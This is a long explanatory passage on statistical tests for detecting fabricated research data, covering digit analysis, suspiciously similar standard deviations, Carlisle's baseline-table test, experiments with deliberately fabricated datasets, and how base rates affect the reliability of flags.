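A perfectly uniform distribution of last digits is sometimes a warning sign. In 2021 Data Colada, the blog Simonsohn runs with Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, published an analysis, begun by a group of anonymous researchers, of a well-known experiment on honesty. Customers of a car insurer had written their current mileage on a form and signed a promise of honesty at either the top or the bottom. The data file covered 13,488 policies and included an earlier mileage reading for each car.

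Many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000, as expected when people report large numbers. The readings from the experiment, which thousands of customers had supposedly written on a paper form, showed no such preference, with 17,500 no more likely than 17,498. A chi-square test for uniform last digits would have found nothing wrong, because the digits were uniform when they should have shown rounding.

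Data Colada concluded that somebody had created the later readings by adding a random number between 0 and 50,000 to each earlier one. This would remove the rounding, since a round number plus a random one is seldom round. It would also explain why the distances driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with an abrupt cutoff at 50,000.

Some of the earlier readings were also unsound. For the first car on each policy, 6,744 readings were in the font Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria, but only the Calibri readings had the usual rounding. Cambria policies also tended to have a Calibri "twin" whose mileages were lower by less than 1,000, apparently because someone had duplicated the original rows and added a small random number to each mileage. Tsur (2021), in *Replicating a fraud detection analysis*, reran the analysis from the public file and found the same rounding patterns, along with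 a mislabelled graph in the blog post.

No one could tell from the digits who had changed the file. Dan Ariely, one of the paper's authors, had obtained it from the insurer and said he had no other involvement with the data. The insurer told Fountain (2023, *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?*) that it had supplied data on only about 3,700 policies and that someone had manipulated the data and added fabricated entries. The journal retracted the paper.

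Round numbers were also unusually rare in the data for another paper that Ariely co-wrote, a 2002 study of deadlines. Participants estimated how many minutes they spent on three proofreading tasks. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, found that 11.7% of the estimates were round, close to the 10% expected by chance. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 85% were round. Among the file's other problems, 18 of the 20 people in one group had exactly the same three proofreading scores as another participant. The journal retracted the paper two days after this analysis appeared, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering* (2026). Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that it was unclear how this had happened.

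### Too few digits in a summary table

All of these analyses except Diekmann's relied on raw data. A summary table rarely has enough digits for a test. The coffee table, with two means and two SDs, has only four last digits. Even 40 would be too few to detect moderate digit preferences. If the proportions in the worked example came from 40 digits instead of 200, the chi-square would fall from 20.0 to 4.0, and about nine in ten sets of honest data would score higher. Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen planned digit tests on just 25 values each in *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication*. In the resulting study, *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, digit tests did no better than chance.

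Even a longer table may be unsuitable for digit tests. The average of 25 whole-number ratings is a multiple of 0.04, so its second decimal is always even. With 20 ratings, it is always 0 or 5. A last-digit test would flag a long table of such means even if every one were correct. First-digit tests are no more useful, because average ratings stay within the scale. Diekmann found that published means and SDs fit Benford's law much worse than regression coefficients did.

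Authors who print more decimals than they need make the test easier. Walter and Richards describe a cell-culture case in which the reported means had five digits and the SDs three or four, so each number supplied several usable digits. The digits looked uniform at four of the five concentrations tested. At the fifth, they gave a chi-square of 26.22. A value that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests, or about once in 100 sets of five. The scientist did not admit to the allegations but accepted sanctions and agreed to retract several articles.

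Investigators can also pool digits from many papers by one author. *Detecting Academic Fraud Using Benford Law* (Horton, Krishna-Kumar and Wood) compared first digits in 37 retracted articles by the accounting professor James Hunton with those in unretracted articles. Pooling gives investigators enough digits to test, but a deviation in the pooled digits does not show which papers contain invented numbers.

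## Standard deviations and baseline tables that are too similar or too different

As few as three standard deviations can look suspiciously similar, even in a summary table with too few digits to test, because people who invent results often include less variation between samples than chance would produce.

### How similar honest standard deviations can be

If measurements are roughly bell-shaped with a true SD of σ, the SD of a sample of n people typically misses σ by about

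σ / √(2(n − 1))

For a sample of 15 people and a true SD of 25, the standard error of the sample SD is about 25/√28, or 4.7. About a third of genuine samples would have an SD below 20 or above 30.

The psychologist Lawrence Sanna and three colleagues tested the theory that height makes people kinder. Their participants walked up to a theatre stage, went down into the orchestra pit or stayed level, and then poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. On average, people in the pit poured more than twice as much as people on the stage, yet the reported SDs for the three groups of 15 hardly differed (25.09, 24.58 and 25.65).

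Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, estimated how often chance would produce such similar SDs:

1. Measure how much the three SDs differ by calculating their own standard deviation, which is 0.54.
2. Have a computer draw three samples of 15 from bell-shaped distributions with the reported means and a shared SD of 25.11.
3. Calculate how much the three simulated SDs differ, and repeat the whole experiment 100,000 times.
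4. Count the simulated experiments with a result of 0.54 or less. Here 1.3% had one.

The shared SD favours the authors, because groups with different true SDs would produce such similar results even less often.

For three groups, a formula gives almost the same answer without a simulation. Simonsohn divides 0.54 by the typical error of one SD (4.58 by a slightly different formula), which gives a ratio r of 0.117. The chance of a ratio this small is about

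1 − e^(−r²) = 1 − e^(−0.0137) = .014

The paper's two other experiments had ratios of 0.238 and 0.167, with simulated p-values of .053 and .026. None of the three results would justify an accusation, but only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had an average ratio as low as this one's.

Simonsohn ran the test because the SDs already looked too similar, so even a p-value of .00015 is weaker evidence than it appears. He therefore tested other papers. Other researchers who used similar tasks reported much more varied SDs, so the tasks were not the cause. An earlier paper by Sanna, with six to nine groups per experiment, had SDs so similar that chance would produce them less than once in 58 billion papers. Simonsohn also compared sets of two or three groups. All 17 of Sanna's sets had a ratio of 0.25 or less, compared with 4 of 39 sets from a recent issue of a psychology journal. Four is about what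 chance would produce, since roughly 6% of genuine sets of three and 20% of genuine sets of two have ratios that low.

The raw data ruled out a typing error in the table. They also showed that the range was almost the same across the groups within each experiment: 10, 10 and 10 in one, 76, 76 and 74 in another, and 28, 26 and 28 in the third. The highest and lowest values vary a great deal between genuine samples.

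In a second case, the means were too similar. The social psychologist Dirk Smeesters and a colleague gave 169 people a general-knowledge quiz in twelve groups, and expected six groups to do well and six badly. The six high means lay between 11.43 and 12.07 correct answers, and the six low ones between 9.07 and 9.78. With about 14 people per group, the means within each set would typically have a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 in genuine data, even if the true means were identical. The reported means had a standard deviation below 0.25 in each set, and only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced means this similar. Smeesters suggested that a coding mistake in two questions might be responsible, but wrongly marked questions add noise, which would have made the means less similar.

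The raw data from another Smeesters study contained a different anomaly. Participants who said they would pay more for one of two nearly identical T-shirts tended to say they would pay less for the other (a correlation of −.67). When Simonsohn repeated the study, the correlation was +.80.

Both researchers resigned, and a university committee found Smeesters guilty of fraud, according to Discover's *Using Science to Sniff out Science That's Too Good to Be True*. Simonsohn also mentions a third researcher whose results were almost certainly fraudulent. The raw data were unavailable, so nobody could confirm the suspicion or clear the researcher.

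### Carlisle's test for randomised trials

Simonsohn had to assume that Smeesters's groups had the same true mean. The design of a randomised trial guarantees something close to this. Most trial reports begin with a baseline table, which compares the groups' age, weight and so on before treatment. Chance alone decides who joins which group, so it should explain any differences in the table. If a reader calculates a p-value for each row, p-values from genuine data should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below .05 and 5% above .95. An author who invents well-matched groups will produce too many p-values near 1.

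John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, applied this idea in 2012 to 168 trials by Yoshitaka Fujii. By 2017 Fujii had 183 retractions, more than any other researcher on the Retraction Watch (2017) list. Carlisle's first formula contained a mistake. A corrected analysis in 2015 reduced the number of Fujii's trials with a p-value below .00001 from 24 to 12 but did not change the overall conclusion.

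The current method combines the rows into one p-value per trial. Brown (2017), in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs*, gives an example with five rows, whose p-values are .95, .84, .43, .75 and .92:

1. Convert each p-value into a z-score, its position on the standard bell curve. A p-value of .50 becomes 0 and .95 becomes 1.64.
2. Add up the z-scores, which gives 4.54.
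3. Divide by the square root of the number of rows: 4.54/√5 = 2.03.
4. Find the probability of a value at least this high, which is .021.

Five more rows with p-values between .78 and .87 would lower the result to .0018. A combined p-value near 0 means the groups are too similar, and one near 1 means they are too different. Klang and Olsson (2026) write in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* that Carlisle calculates each row's p-value in two or three ways and keeps the one closest to .5, which gives authors some benefit of the doubt.

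### One table from a retracted study

Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, examine a retracted paper by Fujii about 24 dogs that received one of three doses of a sedative. The baseline table has eight rows, including these four:

| Mean (SD) before treatment | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 141 (15) | 143 (10) | 140 (12) |
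| Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | 130 (15) | 132 (12) | 131 (11) |
| Right atrial pressure (mm Hg) | 5 (2) | 5 (2) | 5 (2) |
| Cardiac output (litres per minute) | 2.2 (0.5) | 2.2 (0.4) | 2.3 (0.4) |

With eight dogs per group, the average heart rates of groups 1 and 2 would typically differ by about 6 beats per minute, but they differ by only 2. Proschan and Shaw convert each difference between these two groups to a z-score, square it and add up the squares. For eight rows of genuine data, the sum would be 8 on average, but for this table it is 0.26. If the rows were independent, the probability of a sum this low would be about 0.00001.

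But the rows are not independent, because they describe the same dogs. If two groups happen to have similar blood pressure, they will probably have similar cardiac output too, so the test counts one coincidence twice. Proschan and Shaw calculate that the p-value would be .0055 if every pair of rows had a correlation of 0.9, and .14 if the correlations were perfect. They consider 0.9 unrealistically high, so the table still deserved an investigation. However, they warn against ever concluding fraud from a calculation that assumes independence.

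Their calculation also treats the printed means as exact. Groups 1 and 2 have identical printed means in four of the eight rows, but two printed 5s could stand for 4.6 and 5.4. If the unrounded means in these four rows differ by as much as rounding typically hides, the sum rises to about 0.9. The p-value, assuming independent rows, is then about .001, a hundred times larger. The case against Fujii was much stronger than this because it drew on many trials.

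### The survey of 5,087 trials

Carlisle (2017), in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, tested every suitable trial published in six anaesthetic journals and two leading general medical journals between 2000 and 2015. The survey covered 72,261 means of 29,789 variables in 5,087 trials.

| | Expected by chance | 5,015 unretracted trials | 72 retracted trials |
|---|---|---|---|
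| Combined p-value within .05 of 0 or 1 | 10% | 15.2% | 43% |
| Beyond a threshold of 1 in 10,000 | about 0.01% | 1.6% (82 trials) | 11% (8 trials) |

Retracted trials were clearly more likely to have extreme p-values. But only eight of the 72 crossed the strict threshold, and seven of those were Fujii's. Some of the other 64 may have had genuine data, since journals also retract trials for lacking ethical approval.

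A normal baseline table is therefore weak evidence that a trial is genuine. One group of researchers had told readers they could generally trust the trials in certain spine journals because the baseline tables looked random. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* reanalyzes those trials and calls it unwise to infer fraud or its absence from such tables.

For 43 unretracted trials, the probability was below one in a million billion. The numbers in those tables cannot be right, but that does not make fraud the likeliest explanation. Brown looked at three flagged trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found a possible innocent explanation for each:

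| Trial | Combined p-value | Possible explanation | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B in children | .00002 | One of the three scores is the sum of the other two | .001 |
| Childhood epilepsy | .0004 | A mean IQ of 92.0 may be a typing error for 103.0 | about .14 |
| Psoriasis | .006 | The authors labelled SDs as standard errors | .79 |

In the psoriasis trial, Carlisle had converted the supposed standard errors into SDs, which gave the patients' ages an absurd SD of about 80 years and made any difference between the groups look tiny. Mislabelling standard errors as SDs, as in the coffee example, makes ordinary differences look huge. Brown also doubted that very different groups are a good sign of fabrication. An author who invents a baseline table wants to show that the randomisation worked, and large differences would only attract a reviewer's attention.

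The *New England Journal of Medicine* contacted the researchers behind eleven flagged trials and resolved ten cases within a week. Carlisle had been wrong about five, and in the other five the authors had used the wrong statistical term, which the journal corrected. Only the eleventh, PREDIMED, had a serious problem, and it was faulty randomisation rather than fabrication. This Spanish trial of about 7,500 people had reported that a Mediterranean diet prevents heart disease. *What does the PREDIMED trial retraction and reboot mean* (2018) reports that the faulty randomisation affected 21% of the participants. At one site, for example, staff had let other members of a participant's household join the study. The authors retracted the paper and published a new analysis with much the same result.

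### Correlated rows

Statisticians disagree about how much correlation between baseline variables matters. Simulations by Mark Bolland and colleagues suggested that it does not affect the distribution of baseline p-values. Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, found that it greatly increases false alarms. Both findings can be right. Each p-value, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a chart of p-values from very many honest trials will be flat. Within a single trial, however, correlated p-values rise and fall together, so an extreme combined result is more likely.

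Betensky and Chiou were responding to Bolland's analysis of 33 trials by the bone researcher Yoshihiro Sato and colleagues. Of the 513 baseline p-values in that analysis, 52% were above .8, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A test of whether the p-values were evenly spread gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁸². Betensky and Chiou simulated honest trials of the same sizes and applied a test that should wrongly reject 5% of them. The test rejected 15% when the baseline variables had correlations of 0.4, and 36% when the correlations were between 0.4 and 0.9. They concluded that Bolland's result was reliable only if the variables were uncorrelated, which was not plausible.

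That goes too far, because they counted how often honest trials gave a p-value below .05, and even a rate of 36% does not explain a p-value of 10⁻⁸². Sato also admitted the fraud. Their warning applies more to borderline results than to this one.

Klang and Olsson measured the effect of correlation on ordinary trials. They extracted baseline data by hand from 568 trials that the medical database PubMed had added in February 2022. Of these, 26.2% had a combined p-value within .05 of 0 or 1. They then recalculated the p-values under different assumptions about the correlation between rows:

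| Assumed correlation | Too similar (5% expected) | Too different (5% expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 18.3% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the excess of trials with suspiciously similar groups, the pattern most suggestive of fabrication. The excess of trials with very different groups is harder to explain. Mislabelled SDs and standard errors could account for 23 of those 104 trials, but Klang and Olsson did not correct for mislabelling and correlation together.

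They conclude that the method seems to withstand most criticism, partly because tables with more than seven rows had more extreme results than shorter tables (34.6% against 18.9%), so the flags did not come mainly from a single odd number in a short table. But correlation between rows would produce the same pattern. According to Proschan and Shaw, a correlation of 0.5 raises the false-positive rate of their test from 5% to 9% with five rows, 15% with ten and 54% with a hundred.

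### Rounded and skewed data

Rounding hides small differences, and skewed measurements such as length of hospital stay can also distort the expected spread of p-values. Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, showed that p-values from skewed or yes/no data are not evenly spread even when the randomisation is sound. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* therefore used p-values from a large number of authentic trials for comparison, since these already include the usual effects of rounding. But this comparison does not fully account for the correlation between baseline variables within a single trial.

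Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, replaced the p-values with t values. In an honest table, the t values for the differences between two groups scatter around zero with a spread of about 1. Barnett's program estimates the probability that the spread is narrower or wider than that, and flags a table if the probability exceeds .95. It can also use percentages, which Carlisle's method leaves out. Barnett compared it with a test for evenly spread p-values (a relative of Carlisle's method, not the method itself) on 500 simulated trials of each kind:

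| Simulated tables | Flagged by the p-value test | Flagged by Barnett's program |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, skewed data | 43.8% | 1.2% |
| Honest, yes/no data from small groups | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| Honest, heavily rounded means | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| Honest, strongly correlated rows | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Half the values copied from one group to the other | 95.0% | 16.0% |

Barnett's program misses most of the copied tables, but it raises far fewer false alarms unless rows are strongly correlated. Differences cannot be smaller than zero, so it takes many rows to show that they are too small, whereas one huge difference is enough to show that the groups are too different.

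Barnett also ran the program on 2,245 published trials and it flagged 18.3% as too different and 3.6% as too similar. Many of the most extreme results came from misread tables, such as one where the software read "15,170 (7,213)" as three separate numbers. Other flags exposed real mistakes, such as an SD of zero for height, which would mean that every participant was the same height. One study with very similar groups had been mistaken for a trial, but it had deliberately matched its participants by age and sex. A few trials did have strikingly similar groups, including one in which all twelve t values lay between −0.7 and 0.5. Barnett recommends the program for checking trials or authors already under suspicion, since tables vary too much for reliable automatic screening.

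### Outcomes that vary too differently

A baseline table can be genuine even if someone changed the results afterwards. In *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials*, Hujoel and Hujoel (2026) therefore compare the SDs of the groups' results after treatment. They divide each SD by its mean, because larger values often vary more. They flag a trial if the groups differ significantly and one group's relative spread is less than 0.58 or more than 1.6 times the other's, limits they derived from 175 diabetes trials.

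The rule flagged 19 of 226 diabetes trials. Eighteen of the 19 had at least one other problem, but for many the only other problem was an unsuitable or unspecified statistical test. Chance may also explain several flags, since the 19 trials tended to be small. In simulations of honest trials, the rule flagged roughly 7% of those with 20 patients per group and fewer than 1% of those with 250.

Hujoel and Hujoel also simulated fraud by replacing the worst results in the treatment group with copies of the best one. The rule flagged 35% of the small trials when they replaced half the group and 90% when they replaced four fifths. In the large trials, it flagged only about a tenth and a third, respectively. The rule also flags, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, a 2009 trial by Joachim Boldt, an anaesthetist with many retracted papers. But the trial's very small SDs had helped to raise suspicion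 originally, so this is not an independent test of the rule.

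## How well the tests separate fabricated from genuine results

Many of these tests became known through their use on papers by authors such as Fujii and Sanna, whose results had already seemed odd to someone. Crone and Green warn that methods developed this way may not work on fabrications that nobody has noticed. Researchers also cannot measure a test's sensitivity or false-positive rate from famous cases, because nobody knows how many fabricated papers the test would have missed. To measure both, they need results they know were fabricated and comparable results they can trust.

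### Psychologists paid to fabricate

Chris Hartgerink, who had posted the statcheck reports on PubPeer, ran two experiments with three colleagues in which they paid psychologists to fabricate results. The experiments were first published as *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, and Hartgerink (2020) describes them in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*.

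The first experiment used the anchoring effect, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just considered. In the classic study, people estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. Their average guess was 45% if they had first considered whether the figure was more or less than 65%, and 25% if they had started from 10%. The genuine results came from Many Labs 1, a project in which 36 laboratories repeated the same experiments and published all their data. Each laboratory asked about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born per day in the United States.

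Hartgerink and colleagues emailed 1,000 psychologists and received 39 invented sets of results, all for the same four questions. Each participant made up 16 means and 16 SDs for groups of 25 men or 25 women who had seen either a high or a low anchor. The results had to show an anchoring effect but no difference between the sexes. A spreadsheet ran the significance tests as the participant typed and displayed a tick when a result met the requirements. Participants could earn a $30 gift card, plus $50 if their set was among the three hardest to detect.

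The table gives each test's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated set looks more suspicious on the test than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of .5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show how many sets had a p-value below .01.

| Test | AUC | Fabricated sets flagged (of 39) | Genuine sets flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
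| Non-significant p-values too high (sex differences) | .50 | 12 | 6 |
| Non-significant p-values too high (sex × anchor) | .52 | 11 | 8 |
| All 16 SDs too similar, judged by their standard deviation | .26 | 0 | 0 |
| All 16 SDs too similar, judged by their range | .54 | 39 | 36 |
| SDs too similar within each question and anchor, judged by their range | .83 | 9 | 0 |
| Both p-value tests combined with the first SD test | .58 | 19 | 16 |
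| Anchoring effect too large | .73 to .76 | – | – |

The p-value test is related to Carlisle's method and looks for groups that differ too little. It was useless here, probably because the spreadsheet displayed those p-values and participants could adjust any that looked too perfect. In Stapel's case, a similar test had detected similarities between the means of different papers, which a fabricator is less likely to check. The p-value test also flagged six and eight genuine sets at a threshold where honest data should produce fewer than one.

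The planned test of the SDs assumed that all 16 had the same true value, although they came from quantities as different as miles and births. One version flagged none of the datasets, while the other flagged all of them, genuine and fabricated. The second result is puzzling, because such different measurements should make the SDs look too varied, not too similar. The test worked much better when Hartgerink and colleagues compared only SDs for the same question and anchor. It then detected 9 of the 39 fabricated sets (23%) with no false positives. But they ran 28 variants of the SD test and had planned only one in advance, so the AUC of .83 is probably too high.

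Fabricators also exaggerated the effect they were asked to produce. The median correlation between anchor and answer was .89 in the fabricated datasets and .66 in the genuine ones. For each question, more than half of the fabricated effects were larger than all 36 genuine ones. Eleven fabricators said they had used a random number generator, and their effects were harder to distinguish from genuine ones (average AUC .60, compared with .80 for the other 28). The groups were small, so this difference is only suggestive.

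The second experiment used raw data from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and take longer when the word spells a different colour. Hartgerink and colleagues used 21 genuine data sets from a later Many Labs project and 28 invented ones, mostly from psychologists at Dutch universities, who received €100 each. Each data set contained 25 people's average response times and SDs, given separately for matching and conflicting colours.

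| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| First digits follow Benford's law | .02 to .55 |
| Last digits are uniform | .38 to .51 |
| Correlations between means and SDs resemble genuine ones | .55 to .83 |
| Ten tests combined | .96 |
| Stroop effect too large | .98 |
| SDs too similar | 1.00 |

For average response times, Benford's law fitted the invented data better than the genuine data, and the test flagged all 49 sets. Response times cover too narrow a range for the law, because nobody answers within 50 milliseconds and few people need more than 2,000. The last digits of the invented numbers were spread about as evenly as those of the real ones, which contradicts the idea that people cannot make up random digits.

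The SD test separated fabricated from genuine data perfectly, but only by comparison with the genuine sets. Every data set, genuine or fabricated, had a p-value of .006 or less, so screening papers one at a time against a conventional threshold would have flagged all 21 honest laboratories.

Hartgerink and colleagues recommend comparing a suspect result with genuine data on the same topic. In a trial with many hospitals, the other hospitals can provide that data. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* describes a method that, with some settings, flagged a known fraudulent centre every time and had a false-positive rate of about 2%. Published papers are a poorer reference because journals prefer striking results. This inflates published effects, just as fabrication does, so invented effects stand out less.

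### Retracted papers and similar papers

Volunteers who invent a data set for a gift card may fabricate data differently from researchers whose careers depend on it. Crone's (2025) master's thesis, *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, uses real cases instead. It compares 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 control papers on similar topics, chosen where possible from the same journals and years.

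| Result | Retracted papers | Control papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect size | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Papers with too many high p-values | 0% | 3.1% |
| Means that failed GRIM | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Means and SDs that failed GRIMMER | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| p-values inconsistent according to statcheck | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Decision errors according to statcheck | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Effect size, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation, was the only measure that clearly differed between the retracted papers and the controls in the expected direction. GRIM and GRIMMER barely distinguished the two sets of papers, and the retracted papers had fewer reporting errors than the controls.

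These results make sense if the authors invented raw data and analysed them with ordinary software, because statistics computed from invented data are still consistent with each other. Diederik Stapel, who wrote many of the retracted papers, often made up entire data sets. statcheck is good at finding reporting errors, but a fabricated paper may not contain any.

Crone suggests that fabricators may report their numbers with special care, so unusually few errors in a paper could be a subtle hint of fraud. The evidence for this is thin, because statcheck could read only 34 of the retracted papers, and so many were by Stapel that the low error rate may reflect his habits.

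The GRIM results have a different weakness, which is that they rely on estimated group sizes. Most papers did not give the size of each group, so Crone divided the total equally and rounded down. For 50 people in four groups, this gives 12 per group, although at least one group must have been larger. Crone thinks wrong sizes may have hidden errors, but they should more often have made correct means look wrong, because a correct mean for 13 people is usually impossible for 12. Since 98% of means passed, either the estimates were mostly right or many means came from groups and scales for which nearly any value is possible. In the second case, the comparison provides little evidence about GRIM.

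Effect sizes separated fabricated from genuine results best, but Crone's thesis does not measure how well they would work as a screen. Crone could compare 36 retracted papers individually with their own controls, and 19 (53%) had significantly larger effects. Crone did not run the same comparison on the controls, so there is no matching figure for honest papers. The significance tests also treated several effects from one paper as independent. Large effects may have drawn attention to some of these authors, in which case fabricators with modest effects are missing from the sample.

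### What patient-level data add

A journal can ask authors for individual patient data as well as the paper. Carlisle, who invented the baseline test and is an editor at *Anaesthesia*, assessed 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which authors supplied a spreadsheet of individual patients' measurements, and in 6 of the 373 trials (2%) without one.

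Unlike in Hartgerink's experiments, nobody knew which data were fabricated. "False" was Carlisle's own judgement, and it covered incorrect calculations as well as copied blocks of data and impossible values. Carlisle called 40 of the 153 trials (26%) "zombies", meaning that their flaws would have justified retraction, whether the authors had lied or were incompetent. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites the 26% as trials with fabricated data, which is a stronger claim than Carlisle made.

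The two groups of trials also differed from the start. Until March 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only when something looked suspicious, such as odd baseline data or an author with a bad record. This applied to 16 of 314 trials. After that, the journal requested them for every trial from seven countries that submitted many papers: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. According to *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024), it also requested them for any trial it had provisionally accepted. In this period, 137 of 212 trials had a spreadsheet. *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020) calls the 153 trials with spreadsheets a "biased, select sample".

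Selection explains part of the gap, since half of the 16 hand-picked trials had false data. A fairer comparison counts every trial from the seven countries, with or without a spreadsheet, before and after the policy change. By Carlisle's country figures, the share with false data rose from 12 of 184 (7%) to 50 of 126 (40%). Submissions are unlikely to have become that much worse within a year. Carlisle may have become stricter, but most of the increase probably came from having the spreadsheets.

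Among trials with spreadsheets in the second period, Carlisle found false data at similar rates in those from the seven countries (48 of 108, or 44%) and those from elsewhere (12 of 29, or 41%). The problems were far more serious in the first group, which had 34 zombie trials against one in the second. However, most of the 29 trials from elsewhere had reached provisional acceptance, so the worst may already have been rejected.

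Even with spreadsheets, Carlisle missed some signs of fabrication. In one trial, one group's columns contained repeated sequences of numbers that went unnoticed until the paper's fourth revision. Its authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Ioannidis notes that most of the zombie trials had blatant faults like this, so more skilful fabricators probably went undetected. Nobody else assessed the same trials independently, so it is unclear how often a second expert would have agreed with Carlisle.

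The summary statistics revealed very little, and only three zombie trials were identified without a spreadsheet. In one, 21 of 23 p-values were wrong, which recomputation would catch. Another reported 32 proportions whose numerators were all even, and the third had copied data from a published paper.

Carlisle's baseline test also did poorly. With a threshold of .01, it flagged 12 of the 73 trials with false data (16%) and 13 of the other 453 (3%). Even these figures may overstate its accuracy. Low baseline p-values prompted most of the early requests for spreadsheets, so Carlisle was more likely to find false data in trials that the test had already flagged.

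Bramley and colleagues looked for other clues in 209 of the trials from the second period. Carlisle had classed 35 of them as bad enough for retraction, all of which had spreadsheets, but nothing in the manuscripts could reliably identify these 35. They had slightly fewer authors than the rest (a median of five, against seven) and reached the journal sooner after recruitment ended (149 days, against 309). All 35 were single-centre trials, but so were 168 of the other 174. The p-values for the main result looked much the same in both groups.

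This finding is partly circular, because Carlisle's labels came mostly from the spreadsheets. Trials without a spreadsheet were unlikely to be counted among the 35, however bad their data were. The finding is still discouraging for readers who have only the published paper, since just six of the 209 manuscripts offered open data. Asking for the data can reveal problems. *Can I trust this paper?* describes a journal editor who requested the data behind 41 papers with suspiciously beautiful results. The authors withdrew 21 of them at once, and the editor rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results.

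### How many flags are right

In Hartgerink's experiments, more than half of the data sets were fabricated. A journal's submissions presumably contain a much smaller share, and this changes how much a flag means. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers are fabricated, and that a test has a sensitivity of 40% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fabricated papers | 40 | 60 |
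| 900 genuine papers | 45 | 855 |

The test flags 85 papers, and 40 of them are fabricated, so 47% of the flags are right. In general, if b is the share of all papers that are fabricated (the base rate),

share of flags that are right = b × sensitivity / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

Passing the test is only mildly reassuring. Of the 915 papers without a flag, 60 (6.6%) are fabricated, compared with 10% of all papers.

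The same test gives very different results at other base rates:

| Fabricated papers | True flags per 1,000 papers | False flags per 1,000 papers | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 49 | 14% |
| 10% | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| 50% | 200 | 25 | 89% |

A test can be useful in a misconduct investigation but a nuisance when a journal applies it to every submission, because its detections are less reliable when fabrication is rare. Hartgerink and colleagues calculate that if 2% of papers were fabricated and 5% of genuine ones failed the test, only 29% of the papers it flagged would be fabricated, even if it caught every fabrication. They mistakenly add that about one in three detections would then be false, when the correct figure is about seven in ten. The 2% is also a rough guess, based on surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to misconduct at least once, and the share of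 fabricated papers could be higher or lower.

The false-positive rate matters as much as the base rate, and small studies estimate it imprecisely. The best SD test in the anchoring experiment flagged none of 36 genuine sets, but a test with a true false-positive rate of 8% would also flag none about one time in twenty. With a sensitivity of 23% and a base rate of 10%, the share of flagged sets that are fabricated could therefore be anywhere from 24%, if the false-positive rate is 8%, to 100%, if it is zero.

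Sensitivity is also uncertain because, as Hujoel and Hujoel point out, nobody knows how most fabricators work, so any measured sensitivity applies only to the kind of fabrication in that study. An author who copies one good result over several bad ones leaves different traces from one who invents a table of means.

### Combining tests that depend on one another

If a flag from one test is right only 47% of the time, an obvious remedy is to require flags from two tests. The calculation is easier with odds. With a base rate of 10%, the odds of fabrication are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 40/5 = 8, giving 8 to 9. If a second, equally good test also flags the paper and the tests are independent, the odds rise to 64 to 9, a probability of 88%.

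Two tests are independent here if, among genuine papers, those that fail the first test are no more likely than the rest to fail the second, and the same is true among fabricated papers. Tests that use the same table are rarely independent. For example, if an honest author labels standard errors as "SD", that one mistake will make the t value look wrong and the baseline groups look too different.

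Suppose this kind of overlap makes half of the 45 genuine papers that fail the first test also fail the second. About 22 genuine papers then have two flags, as do 16 fabricated papers if the tests are still independent for that group. Only about 42% of the papers with two flags are then fabricated, so two flags are slightly weaker evidence of fabrication than one.

Combining p-values has the same problem. Fisher's method, which Hartgerink and colleagues used, adds up the logarithms of k p-values:

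χ² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

Fisher's method combines k p-values by adding their natural logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2. If the tests are independent and the data are genuine, this total follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Ten p-values of .05 give a total of 59.9 and a combined p-value of about .000007. But if all ten tests measure the same quirk of the data, they amount to one test, and the correct p-value is still .05.

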